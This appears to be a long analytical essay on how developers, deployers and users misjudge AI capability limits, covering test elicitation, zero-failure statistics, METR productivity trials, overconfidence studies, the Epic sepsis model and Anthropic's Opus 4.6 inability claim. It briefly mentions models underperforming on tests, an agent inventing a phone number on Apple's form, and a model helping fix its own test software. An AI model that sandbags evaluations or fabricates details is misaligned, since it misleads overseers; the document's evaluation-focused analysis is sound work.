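Designers of some systems can write down the limits before anyone uses the system. Makers of driverless cars specify an *operational design domain*, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and times of day for which they designed the car. In June 2023, for example, California allowed Mercedes-Benz to offer its Drive Pilot system on certain highways, in daylight, at up to 40 miles an hour. The permit excluded roadworks, heavy rain and heavy fog. A map, a clock and a speedometer are enough to check most of these conditions. Designers can also set the limits well within what the car can manage, to leave a safety margin.

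Unexpected things can still happen inside the boundary. In *Rodney Brooks’ Three Laws of Artificial Intelligence*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks notes that a tumbleweed or a sheet of styrofoam can blow across a permitted road at any time, whereas no unknown piece ever turns up on a chessboard. People deal with such surprises using general knowledge unrelated to driving. Brooks expects a system without that knowledge to need decades of fixes for special cases, so he wants companies to put a "box" around the places where they use AI.

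General-purpose models are not limited to a fixed set of tasks. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) point out in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* that a business owner who wants a model to answer clients' emails will find no standard test for that job. Nor does anything show when a request has gone beyond what the model does well. According to *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), a small change in phrasing, length or formatting can turn a right answer into a wrong one. A deployer can set its own limits, for instance by restricting a chatbot to a menu of twenty questions about deliveries. It can then test all twenty, but it gives up most of what the model could have done.

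### Judging a machine as though it were a person

Without a specification, people guess what a system can do from what they have seen it do. Israelsen and colleagues warned that this works for judging other people but not machines. Part of the reason is the order in which each learns. A student who can solve differential equations can almost certainly add fractions, because schools teach fractions first. An AI model learns from its training data in no such order, so its success at a hard task is weaker evidence that it can do an easy one.

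*Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise* (Brooks, 2015) gives two examples of AI systems that performed a task well but lacked related abilities a person would have. Chess programs could beat any human but couldn't explain, as a human player can, why a type of move was good. Image software could correctly label a photograph as a baby with a stuffed toy, but it couldn't have told a robot where to reach to pick the baby up. Brooks thought it might also label a grotesque collage of body parts as a baby.

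The examples show that the inference is unsafe, but they don't support Brooks's further conclusion that people were "grossly overestimating" what machines would do over the next few decades. Within a few years, software could outline a baby in a photograph. In *Three Laws* he also flatly denied that language models can reason, a judgement that now looks wrong. People may underrate a machine because it lacks a skill that any person in its place would have, just as they may overrate it after one impressive result. Both mistakes come from expecting a machine's abilities to go together as a person's do.

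Vafa and colleagues studied how people make these inferences. They asked people recruited online how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then showed them how the model had answered a different question and let them change their estimate. They collected 18,972 such judgements across 79 kinds of task. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimates. When they did, the changes were regular enough for a small language model to learn to predict. People were more likely to reconsider after seeing a wrong answer than a right one.

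One of the paper's examples shows how a model can become less useful by learning more. Model A can do only arithmetic. Model B can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not the simpler single-variable kind. A user who realises that A can do only arithmetic will give it only arithmetic, and every answer will be right. A user who sees B succeed at arithmetic and multivariable calculus will probably trust it with single-variable calculus too. If she asks equal numbers of all three kinds of question, a third of the answers will be wrong.

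Vafa and colleagues then used the predicted judgements to compare eight models, scoring each on how well people's expectations would match its actual answers. For users who would rely on a model whenever they thought it more likely right than wrong, GPT-4, the strongest model, scored best, at 0.569. For users who insisted on 99% confidence, GPT-4 scored worst, at 0.379, and Alpaca, a much weaker model, scored best, at 0.392. The researchers concluded that larger models can create false confidence when mistakes have serious consequences.

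But that gap is tiny. At the 99% threshold, the score depends almost entirely on how much people would doubt the wrong answers. The figures imply that people would have been a little over 60% confident in the wrong answers of all eight models, and GPT-4 gave fewer wrong answers. So the study is better evidence that people can't tell where any model will fail than that they do worse with stronger models. Participants also saw only one answer before judging, whereas a regular user sees thousands.

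Misjudging a capability limit can lead professionals to do worse work with AI than without it. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2023 experiment with 758 staff of the Boston Consulting Group. On work that involved inventing and marketing a product, consultants with GPT-4 finished 12.2% more tasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced results of 40% higher quality than those without it. On a business case that required combining a spreadsheet with interview notes, 84.5% of the consultants without AI got the right answer, compared with 60.0% and 70.6% in the two groups that used GPT-4.

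The researchers described the boundary of what AI can do as a "jagged frontier", because tasks that seem equally hard to a person can fall on opposite sides of it. They chose a case because GPT-4 would get it wrong, so the result doesn't show how often consultants meet such cases at work, but it does show that many skilled people failed to notice when they had met one. GPT-4 is also long out of date, and newer models will fail on other tasks.

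More recent work examines what people learn from a model's mistakes. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants bid for the use of an AI tool. The researchers expected errors on easy tasks to put people off more than errors on hard ones, because failing at easy tasks would make the tool seem unpredictable. In exploratory analyses, the difficulty of the failed tasks mattered mainly to participants who rarely read or watch anything about AI. Perhaps the others already expected the tool to fail at some easy tasks, though that wouldn't tell them which ones.

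*The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) distinguishes people who overestimate how well AI's power translates into success at their task from people who underestimate it, and asks whether experience corrects them. Experience should help most when errors are obvious and the model stays the same. A programmer whose code won't run finds out at once, but a manager who acts on a plausible but wrong market analysis may never find out. When the developer replaces the model, some of what users have learned about the old one no longer applies.

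### Why a failed test proves little

By Harding and Sharadin's definition, testers can show that a model is able to do something by finding one set of conditions in which it reliably does it. To show that it is unable, they would have to rule out every prompt, tool and setting that anyone might try. A test therefore gives a lower bound on what a model can do. If $s(c)$ is the model's true success rate under conditions $c$, then

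$$\max_c s(c) \ge s(c_{\text{tested}})$$

The left-hand side is the success rate under the best possible conditions, and nobody knows what those are. *Elicitation* means getting closer to them through better prompts, tools, extra training and more computing time. Even thorough elicitation may fall short, because a model may underperform in tests. Surveys of a developer's staff are a poor substitute for elicitation.

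The effect can be large. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (Riegler, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) describes a program for finding security flaws, built around a very small language model. The program also had hand-written components, including a collection of known attacks and a tool that checks whether a suspected flaw crashes the software. The complete program found all nine flaws that the researchers had planted. Without those components, the same model cited the right line of code for two flaws, but none of its findings passed the crash check. Someone could therefore underrate the program by testing only the model, or overrate the model by crediting it with all nine flaws.

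Published research is therefore a poor guide to what AI can't do. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, examined 18,574 papers that tested language models. The typical paper used models well behind the best available at the time of testing. About half of the abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general, and only 21.2% of the full articles on reasoning models disclosed whether the researchers had switched the reasoning on. Small handicaps can also add up. If a test falls 10% short in each of nine respects, such as the tools or the prompt, and the effects are independent, it captures only

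$$0.9^9 \approx 0.39$$

or 39% of what the model could do. In reality the effects overlap, so this is only an illustration. Gringras and Salahshoor didn't repeat the tests with better models, so they don't know how many of the papers' conclusions would change.

A test result can overstate how well a model performs in ordinary use. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) give several reasons in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*. Developers can train a model on tasks that closely resemble the test, and the test's own questions often leak into the training data. Real work is also messier than any test. A test can also understate an agent's skill, for example when the agent fails because a website requires proof that it is human.

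Repeated attempts widen the gap. If a model solves a certain kind of problem 20% of the time, the chance that at least one of ten independent attempts succeeds is

$$1 - 0.8^{10} \approx 0.89$$

A system that succeeds on 20% of its attempts at a task has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. The 20% figure applies to a customer who asks once and can't check the answer, while the 89% figure applies to a hacker who can try ten times and see which attempt worked. A developer would mislead its customers if it gave them the higher figure, and would underestimate the danger from hackers if it relied on the lower one.

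Kapoor and colleagues recommend adding a few long, realistic trials that people study closely. In their first trial, they asked an AI agent to create a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The agent succeeded with one avoidable piece of human help, after it lost track of where some login details were. It also made up a phone number for Apple's form. The trial cost about $1,000, of which only $25 went on writing the app and nearly all the rest on checking whether Apple had approved it. One success shows that the task is possible, which is useful as an early warning. It is weak evidence of reliability, because an agent that succeeds only 5% of the time could still succeed on its only attempt.

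### What a perfect run leaves open

Even a well-designed test has a limited number of trials, and people tend to read too much into a perfect result. Take a hospital that tries its X-ray software on 300 representative scans and finds no mistakes. If the true failure rate is $p$ and the scans are independent, the chance of this happening is $(1-p)^{300}$. The highest failure rate that the hospital can't rule out at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

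$$(1-p)^{300} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.0099$$

So the software might still misread nearly 1% of scans, or about 500 a year if it reads 50,000. Dividing three by the number of trials gives roughly this upper limit on the error rate.

| Trials without a failure | Highest failure rate not ruled out at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
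| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

If 30 of the hospital's 300 scans came from an older type of scanner, the first row shows that the perfect result is compatible with a failure rate of 9.5% on that type. The calculation also assumes that the test scans resemble those the software will be used on. If none of the 300 showed a child, the result gives no direct evidence about children. An overall failure rate also doesn't show which scans the software will misread, because predicting success case by case is a harder problem.

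A developer that tests for a dangerous ability has the opposite worry. Suppose its model fails in all 100 attempts to break into a test network. The same sum shows that the true success rate could be as high as 2.95%. If it were, and outsiders made another 100 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success would be

$$1 - (1 - 0.0295)^{100} \approx 0.95$$

The figure is 95% because an ability with a 5% chance of not appearing in 100 attempts has the same chance of not appearing in the next 100.

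This is the worst case that the test leaves open, and the model may be incapable of breaking in. If we instead assume that every success rate between 0 and 100% was equally likely before the test, then after 100 failures the chance of at least one success in the next 100 attempts is $1 - 101/201$, or about 50%. That is much lower than 95%, but still too high to justify telling the public that the model can't break in.

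Users of a popular model also make far more attempts than any tester can. If the model succeeds at a task once in 1,000 tries, there is a 90% chance that 100 tests will produce no successes, but 10,000 attempts by users will almost certainly produce at least one.

All these calculations treat the attempts as independent, but attempts often aren't. A tester who runs one bad prompt 100 times learns little more than from running it once or twice. Attackers learn from their failures and share what works, so their hundredth attempt may be much better than their first. A developer that can run only 100 trials will usually learn more by varying the methods and testers than by repeating the same attempt.

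### What official documents ask for

Governments have started asking developers and deployers to write down what they know about their systems' limits. In its voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework*, published in January 2023, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asks organisations to document a system's "knowledge limits" and how people will use and oversee its output, but it sets no required test or pass mark. In a 2021 report on explainable AI, NIST had used the same phrase for a stricter requirement, that a system should operate only in the conditions its designers intended and only when it is confident enough in its output. A driverless car can come close to meeting this requirement by checking its map and the weather, but a chatbot that accepts any question has no list of intended conditions to check.

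The European Union's rules are binding, but some of them don't apply yet. Article 13 of the AI Act requires instructions for use only for high-risk systems. This requirement takes effect in December 2027 for recruitment software and other sensitive uses and, according to Riegler and colleagues, in August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

Article 53 requires developers of general-purpose models to give companies that build on a model enough information to understand its "capabilities and limitations". This duty has applied to new models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce it since August 2026. For models that were already on the market, developers have until August 2027 to comply.

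Such documents are more useful when they are detailed. A warning that a model "can make mistakes" gives a deployer a reason to adopt general safeguards, but it doesn't show where specific ones are needed. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) lists what a reader needs to know to interpret a test, including the exact version of the model, its settings and tools, the wording of the prompts and the computing budget. If a law firm learned that a model's translation score came from expert prompts and the best of five attempts, it would know to expect worse results from its own staff's first try with the model.

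A developer can't document a system that someone else hasn't built yet. A company that adds its own tools and instructions to a model may give it abilities or weaknesses that the developer never saw. Riegler and colleagues argue that whoever controls the finished system and can foresee what it will do should be responsible for assessing it. They find that the AI Act has no clear category for a company that only assembles the system.

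## When developers and deployers overrate their systems

A deployer that gets only vague documentation can still try a system on its own work, but it may misjudge whether the system helped. Sixteen experienced programmers tried AI coding tools on their own work in early 2025. By the end they believed the tools had saved them a fifth of their time, but on average they had worked more slowly when using them.

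### A slowdown that felt like a speed-up

In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) report this trial of programmers who had worked on their large open-source projects for an average of five years. They listed bugs to fix and features to add, and forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI on each task. They completed 246 tasks, averaging two hours each. When they could use AI, they mostly chose Cursor Pro, a code editor with an AI assistant, and two versions of Anthropic's Claude that were among the best models at the time.

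Earlier studies often counted lines of code or completed tasks, which can rise without anyone getting more done. In this study, the programmers defined each task before the coin toss, so writing longer code or splitting a task in two couldn't make AI look better.

Becker and Rush's team also asked 34 economists and 54 machine learning experts to predict the result. The table shows each group's average answer applied to a task that takes 100 minutes without AI.

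| | Minutes with AI |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 61 |
| Machine learning experts' forecast | 62 |
| Programmers' forecast | 76 |
| Programmers' belief afterwards | 80 |
| Measured result | 119 |

The measured 19% slowdown has a confidence interval from 2% to 39%, so the true slowdown may have been slight. But even if it was 2%, the programmers' belief that they had saved 20% of their time was wrong by 22 percentage points. So the evidence that they overrated the tools is stronger than the evidence that the tools slowed them down much.

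The programmers were, however, reasonably good at predicting how long each task would take. Their forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, whether or not they used AI. Programmers learn how long bugs take to fix by fixing them, but they don't get to fix the same bug both with and without AI. Each completed about 15 tasks of very different lengths, so a 19% difference would have been hard to spot in their own records.

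Their optimism may have caused part of the slowdown, because they were free to stop using the AI if they knew it was slowing them down. Screen recordings show that they used it on about 84% of the tasks where it was allowed. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions and spent 9% of their time checking and cleaning up its output. Some programmers found working with AI less tiring, which is a good reason to use it but doesn't explain why they thought it was faster.

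Becker and colleagues warn against applying the result to other settings. The projects were large and had strict quality standards, and the programmers knew the code very well, so an AI assistant had less to contribute. Someone starting a small project might have saved a lot of time with the same tools.

### When programmers would not work without AI

METR, the research organisation that ran the trial, began a second one in August 2025 with newer tools, ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. The results (METR, 2026) suggest that the original programmers took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more, and that the new ones took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so neither result rules out that AI made no difference.

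METR nevertheless thinks that AI was probably saving programmers time by then and that its figures are too low. More programmers now refused to do half their work without AI, so the trial lost the people who expected the most from AI. Of those who took part, 30–50% said they had withheld some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which gave people less reason to accept working without AI.

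Some invented figures show how much this can matter. Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. AI cuts four of them to two hours each and makes no difference to the other six, so the total falls from 100 hours to 68, a saving of 32%. If she keeps three of those four tasks out of the trial, the total for the remaining seven falls from 70 hours to 62, a saving of only 11%.

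Some programmers also ran several AI agents at once, or did something else while an agent worked, and found it hard to say how long each task had taken. One programmer finished none of the tasks that the coin toss had assigned to be done without AI.

People don't usually turn down paid work to keep a useless tool, but the refusals don't prove that AI had become useful. The programmers in the first trial would also have said that AI was saving them time. People who won't work without AI may be right about what it does for them, but researchers can test this in a trial only if those people take part.

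### What workers say they gain

In May 2026 METR published a survey of 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and company founders. The median respondent said AI made them three times as fast. METR also used three differently worded questions to ask how much more valuable respondents' work had become, and the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times.

Both kinds of answer can be right. Suppose a researcher spends half of a 40-hour week on work that AI doesn't speed up, and the other half using AI to produce charts and small programs that would have taken her 100 hours by hand. She has done 120 hours' worth of work in 40 hours, three times as fast as without AI. But she would never have spent 100 hours on them, and if they are worth only as much as 40 hours of her ordinary work, the value of her week has risen by half.

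METR suspects that some people exaggerated even the gain in value. Seven respondents put it at ten times or more on at least two of the questions. METR could look at public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. The respondents also estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when it was slowing down the programmers in the first trial. The two groups did different work, so these results don't directly contradict each other.

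METR's staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group. They knew about the first trial, and METR leans towards thinking that this made their answers more accurate. But it may have made them too pessimistic, or AI may help less with the kind of work they do. If METR is right, people can improve a bad estimate by learning that others in their position have guessed too high, even without new evidence about their own work.

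The sample was far from random, and only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied. Still, few surveys of this kind have been larger, and AI companies such as Anthropic use smaller ones to judge how much their models help their own staff.

### Higher scores and the same overestimate

Researchers can measure overrating more directly when every question has a correct answer. Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024), in *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, gave people 20 logic problems from the American law school entrance exam, the same ones Jansen and colleagues had used. The participants worked beside a chat window running GPT-4o, a 2024 model that OpenAI has since replaced, and had to consult it at least once per problem. Afterwards, they estimated how many problems they had got right.

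In a second study, the researchers promised extra money to anyone who estimated accurately, and added a group that worked without AI.

| Group | People | Average score out of 20 | Average estimate | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First study, with AI | 246 | 13.0 | 16.5 | 3.5 |
| Second study, with AI | 245 | 13.3 | 17.1 | 3.8 |
| Second study, without AI | 207 | 9.7 | 13.6 | 3.9 |

In the second study, AI raised scores by more than three and a half points, but it raised people's estimates of their scores by about as much, so the overestimate hardly changed. This doesn't support the popular idea that AI makes people more overconfident. The first study had no comparison group of its own. The researchers used Jansen and colleagues' earlier sample instead, and people in that sample had overestimated less.

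People using AI seem to have misjudged the tool as well as themselves. GPT-4o alone averaged 13.65 on these problems, slightly better than the people using it, but participants in the first study thought it would get nearly 18. A few gave impossible answers above 20, which inflated the average estimate. About 59% described relying heavily on the AI, often pasting in the question and accepting the answer. Someone who submits the AI's answers and believes it is right 90% of the time would expect to score about 18.

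Participants' confidence wasn't much help in finding their errors. In the first study, it averaged 82 out of 100 for right answers and 77 for wrong ones. In the second, when a right and a wrong answer from the same person were picked at random, the person had been more confident in the right one about 62% of the time, compared with 61% without AI.

### Whether AI removes the Dunning–Kruger pattern

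Fernandes and colleagues report that the Dunning–Kruger pattern disappeared when people used AI, but this depends on how one defines the pattern. In the first study, the lowest-scoring group still overestimated by 4.5 points and the highest-scoring group by only 1.7.

The claim comes from a statistical model, in which a person's skill is $\theta$ and her expected proportion of correct answers is $\Phi(\theta)$. Here $\Phi$ converts a position on a bell curve into a proportion between 0 and 1. The proportion she believes she got right is

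$$\Phi\left(\frac{\theta + b}{\sigma}\right)$$

Here $b$ is the optimism that everyone in the group shares, and $\sigma$ measures how poorly people know their own level. If $\sigma$ equals 1, optimism only shifts everyone's estimates upwards, but if $\sigma$ is larger, the estimates also bunch towards the middle, as in the noise-plus-bias account.

The researchers estimated $b = 0.23$ and $\sigma = 1.78$ without AI, and $b = 0.45$ and $\sigma = 1.01$ with it. These estimates give the following results for two imaginary people.

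| Actual share correct | Estimate without AI | Estimate with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 31% | 44% | 48% |
| 84% | 76% | 92% |

Weaker performers overrate themselves whether or not they use AI. AI mainly changes how stronger performers rate themselves, since they underrate themselves without it and overrate themselves with it.

The result is little help in judging the dual-burden account, because the model gives everyone in a group the same $\sigma$ and so can't be used to test whether weak performers have less insight than strong ones. Scores also varied little when people used AI. In the first study everyone outside the bottom group scored 14, 15 or 16, and those scores probably depended more on GPT-4o than on the people using it. Fernandes and colleagues acknowledge that AI may have made people equally skilled and equally unaware of how well they performed.

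They also found that people who claimed more technical knowledge of AI overestimated their scores more. In Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, the researcher Robin Welsch says that "higher AI literacy brings more overconfidence", but the evidence for such a strong claim is thin. The correlation was about 0.2 in both studies, so claimed knowledge accounts for about 4% of the variation in people's errors. Participants also rated their own knowledge, and someone who overrates her exam score may overrate her understanding of AI too. Still, the finding suggests that a deployer shouldn't pick its most self-assured AI user to judge whether a system works.

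### Good output without better self-knowledge

Koch (2026), in *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, uses results like these to argue against the common claim that AI amplifies the Dunning–Kruger effect. That claim depends on the assumption that people's work shows their skill, but with AI, a beginner can hand in work that looks expert. Koch proposes that people then judge themselves by the quality of this output, while their understanding grows much less and their calibration stays the same or gets worse. He calls this *metacognitive decoupling* (metacognition is the monitoring of one's own thinking).

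Hamsa Bastani and colleagues ran a field experiment with nearly a thousand students. Those who practised mathematics with a standard GPT-4 assistant did 48% better during practice than students without one, but 17% worse in a later test without AI. Another version, which made students explain their reasoning before it gave them answers, raised practice results by 127% and largely avoided the later drop. A teacher who saw only the practice results would have concluded that both versions were helping students learn.

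This difference matters most when a deployer relies on people to catch the AI's mistakes. An insurance company may not mind that its clerks couldn't write their reports without AI, as long as the reports are good. But if the same clerks have to check the AI's work, they need to understand the reports, and polished reports aren't evidence that they do.

Koch's account explains why scores and estimates can rise together without calibration improving. His stronger suggestion, that AI widens the gap between belief and performance, fits the first study by Fernandes and colleagues but not the second, in which people without AI overestimated their performance by just as much. Koch also accepts that the direct evidence comes from only a few kinds of task. Some of the research he reviews found that overconfident people can rely on AI too little. In one experiment with 249 people, those who overrated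 their own competence tended to reject good advice from an AI, whereas overrating the AI can lead people to accept bad advice.

He predicts that explanations that merely sound fluent will raise people's confidence more than their accuracy. Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this in *Explaining Too Much?*, with 559 people and ten logic problems. One group saw only the AI's answers, another also saw a summary of its reasoning, and a third saw the full reasoning and then had to press a button to see the answer.

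| What people saw | Average score out of 10 | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 6.2 | 7.9 |
| Answer and summary | 6.1 | 8.1 |
| Full reasoning, then answer | 5.5 | 7.9 |

The summaries made people trust the AI more without improving their scores, and people's estimates of their scores rose too little to rule out chance. The people who saw the full reasoning did worse than the others but thought they had done just as well. Their chat window ran a different model, so the longer text may not be the only cause. The researchers had also chosen a set of problems on which each model got only half the answers right. People used to a more reliable assistant would have overestimated their scores on such a set even if they judged the assistant sensibly in daily use.

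The correlation between people's estimates and their actual scores was at most about 0.1 in all three groups, so a manager would have learned almost nothing about who had done well by asking the participants.

People who use AI do not always overestimate their own performance. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), 704 people predicted how many questions they would get right in a short final test, and on average they did better than they had predicted. People who had worked without AI underestimated their results by 0.9 questions and those who had used an ordinary AI assistant by 0.5, a difference that could be due to chance. Overestimation may therefore depend on the task and on what people have to estimate. People may be more cautious when predicting their result on a coming test than when judging answers they have just handed in.

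### A sepsis alarm in hundreds of hospitals

Hospitals can check a system better than individual users can, because they keep records of what happened to their patients. Yet hundreds of US hospitals adopted a warning system that later did much worse in an independent test than its developer had reported.

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to an infection, and patients do better if doctors treat it early. Epic, which makes patient-record software, built a model to predict which hospital patients would develop sepsis. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), University of Michigan researchers tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays from 2018 and 2019, about 7% of which involved sepsis.

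The Michigan researchers measured accuracy with the *area under the curve*, which is the chance that the model gave a randomly chosen patient who developed sepsis a higher risk score than a randomly chosen patient who didn't. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1. Epic's fact sheet gave figures from 0.76 to 0.83, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds*, but the Michigan researchers got 0.63.

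Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that the model also missed two thirds of the patients with sepsis and often raised false alarms. In 1,000 hospital stays like those in the study, about 70 patients would have sepsis and the model would miss about 47 of them.

Epic disputed the study, and their results differ partly because they measured different things. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says that Epic "isn't wrong in their analysis" but had defined sepsis by billing codes alone, which he considered too imprecise to be useful to hospitals or patients.

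Timing also made a difference. According to Becker's Hospital Review, the Michigan team excluded alerts that came after a clinician had already stepped in. If a doctor suspects sepsis at noon and starts antibiotics, an alarm at three o'clock identifies a patient with sepsis but gives the doctor no new information. A test that counts such alarms as successes can make a model look good at prediction when it is partly recognising what doctors have already noticed.

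So Epic may have measured its model correctly under its own definition and still led hospitals to overrate it. A hospital that read "0.83" would probably have assumed it measured how accurately the model warned staff about patients they hadn't yet recognised as ill. Whether it did depended partly on what counted as sepsis and when the warning arrived.

Hospitals kept using the model. Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* later reported that it was in more than half of US hospitals. They didn't necessarily all believe Epic's figures, since the model came with the record software that many already used. A hospital might have switched it on because that was easy, or kept it because an unreliable warning seemed better than none. But an unreliable model's false alarms take up nurses' time and can teach staff to ignore alerts.

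The same account describes a study of more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals between January 2020 and June 2022. The model's accuracy varied by hospital and tended to be lower where a good alarm was most needed. The University of Michigan reported that it did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses at once.

This roughly fits the argument about missing safeguards, but the hospitals could have found out how well the model worked. Before letting alerts reach nurses, any of them could have run it in the background for a few months and compared its scores with patients' outcomes, using the same kind of records as the Michigan researchers. Both studies describe a model that hospitals were using between 2018 and 2022, so they aren't a guide to current medical AI.

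### Checking the scores that developers publish

Disappointments like this one would be easy to explain if developers routinely exaggerated their test results. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, looked for such exaggeration in the scores of eight leading models from eight developers. It compared their published scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult multiple-choice science questions, with results from its own runs.

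| Model | Published score (%) | Epoch AI's result (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 |

None of the differences was statistically significant. Epoch AI found no sign that any developer had raised its score by asking each question many times and submitting the most common answer.

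The check would probably have missed small exaggerations. Epoch AI's results had a standard error, the typical size of a chance deviation, of 2 to 3 points. A published score had to differ by about twice that much to count as significant, so a developer could have added 3 points without standing out. Six of the eight published scores were higher than Epoch AI's. If one leaves out Mistral Large, whose published score came from an outside tester that the company endorsed, the average difference is

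$$\frac{1.2 + 1.7 - 0.2 + 2.8 + 0.5 + 1.6 + 0.4}{7} \approx 1.1$$

If the seven comparisons are independent, the standard error of this average is about 1.0, so chance could easily explain it. At worst, these developers seem to have overstated their models' scores on this test by a point or two, while Epic's published figures were 13 to 20 points higher than what the Michigan team measured.

The comparison covers only one benchmark and the best model that Epoch AI had tested from each developer. These models were all released between 2023 and 2025. The comparison also doesn't show what a score on science questions means for somebody's work. The programmers in the first METR trial used models with impressive benchmark results, which may well have been correct.

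Outsiders can also run the GPQA Diamond questions on a new model and publish any discrepancy with the developer's reported score, whereas hospitals comparing Epic's figures with their own patients' records first had to decide what counted as sepsis. Knowing that outsiders can check gives a developer a good reason to report its score accurately, much as the prospect of a government review led defence contractors to correct their own scores.

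## When developers underrate their systems

An *inability claim* is a developer's claim that its model cannot do a specific dangerous thing. Such a claim is harder for outsiders to check than a score on science questions, because a model that fails a test may succeed with better prompts or tools. If the claim is wrong, the developer has underrated its model and may leave out necessary safeguards.

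### Could Claude do a junior researcher's job?

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it claimed that the model could not fully do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company. Anthropic treats that ability as a warning sign because models that do AI research on their own might speed up progress too much for the company's safety checks to keep up.

Anthropic had automated tests to support claims that a model couldn't do a researcher's job. On research tasks modelled on its staff's own projects, it had judged any model scoring below 0.6 to be clearly not at a researcher's level. Opus 4.6 scored 0.61, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). Anthropic described most of its AI research tests as *saturated*, meaning that the model scored too high for them to help rule anything out. The tasks were shorter and better defined than a researcher's work, so the high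 scores didn't show that Opus 4.6 could do the job either.

One result also showed how easily a developer can underrate a model. The task was to make a program run faster, and Anthropic estimated that an expert would need about eight hours to make it 200 times faster and 40 hours to make it 300 times faster. Opus 4.6's best result was 190 times with Anthropic's usual *scaffold*, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions, and 427 times with an experimental one. So the same model seemed to match less than a working day of an expert's work or more than a working week, depending on the scaffold.

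Anthropic had another reason to be careful with its tests of Opus 4.6: its staff, under time pressure, had used the model to find and fix faults in the testing software. Anthropic thought the risk was small because it had found no sign that the model had dangerous goals, but it warned that hurried teams may accept changes they don't fully understand.

Some evidence supported the inability claim. Anthropic looked at how its staff used the model and found many research tasks that the model had failed but a junior researcher would have found straightforward. But Anthropic wrote that its decision relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its technical staff.

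### A survey of sixteen people

The survey asked whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher in the respondent's field within three months, given better scaffolding and tools. Eleven people said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two said the model could already do it.

Anthropic then contacted the five participants who had not said "unlikely". Several had given other answers that seemed inconsistent, such as doubting that the model could handle week-long tasks even with human help. According to the company, all five either had an easier or different threshold in mind or became more pessimistic on reflection. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) then stated that "none of the participants believed" the model met the threshold, and rated the risk of a catastrophe from automated research as "very low".

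METR, which ran the programmer trials, concludes in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that the survey provides little evidence about the risk. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who thought the chance was 45% would have ticked the same box as someone who thought it was zero. If all 16 people had put the chance at 40%, Anthropic could still have reported that nobody believed the model met the threshold. METR suggested adding an option for a chance below 1%, or letting people write in any percentage.

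The follow-up may also have made the result more reassuring, because Anthropic asked people to clarify their answers only if those answers implied a higher risk. If five people had misunderstood the question in ways that overstated the risk, some of the other eleven may have misunderstood it in ways that understated it, for instance by forgetting to allow for better tools. METR saw only summaries of the follow-up conversations, but had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone.

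One of the five never directly answered the question. In its original review, METR (2026) objected that Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no. An accurate summary would have been that one person gave no direct answer and the other fifteen, after follow-up, put the chance below 50%. METR expected Anthropic to correct the wording.

The survey's wording may also have influenced the answers. It told people that Anthropic would use their answers to help decide whether the model had reached the threshold, and the table containing the key question was about capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR considered this a minor problem, along with the small sample. The size of the sample matters more if one wants to know what the rest of the staff thought. Even if the 16 had been a random sample and had all sincerely answered "unlikely", up to 17% of technical staff could have disagreed,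 by the same sum as for the hospital's X-ray scans:

$$1 - 0.05^{1/16} \approx 0.17$$

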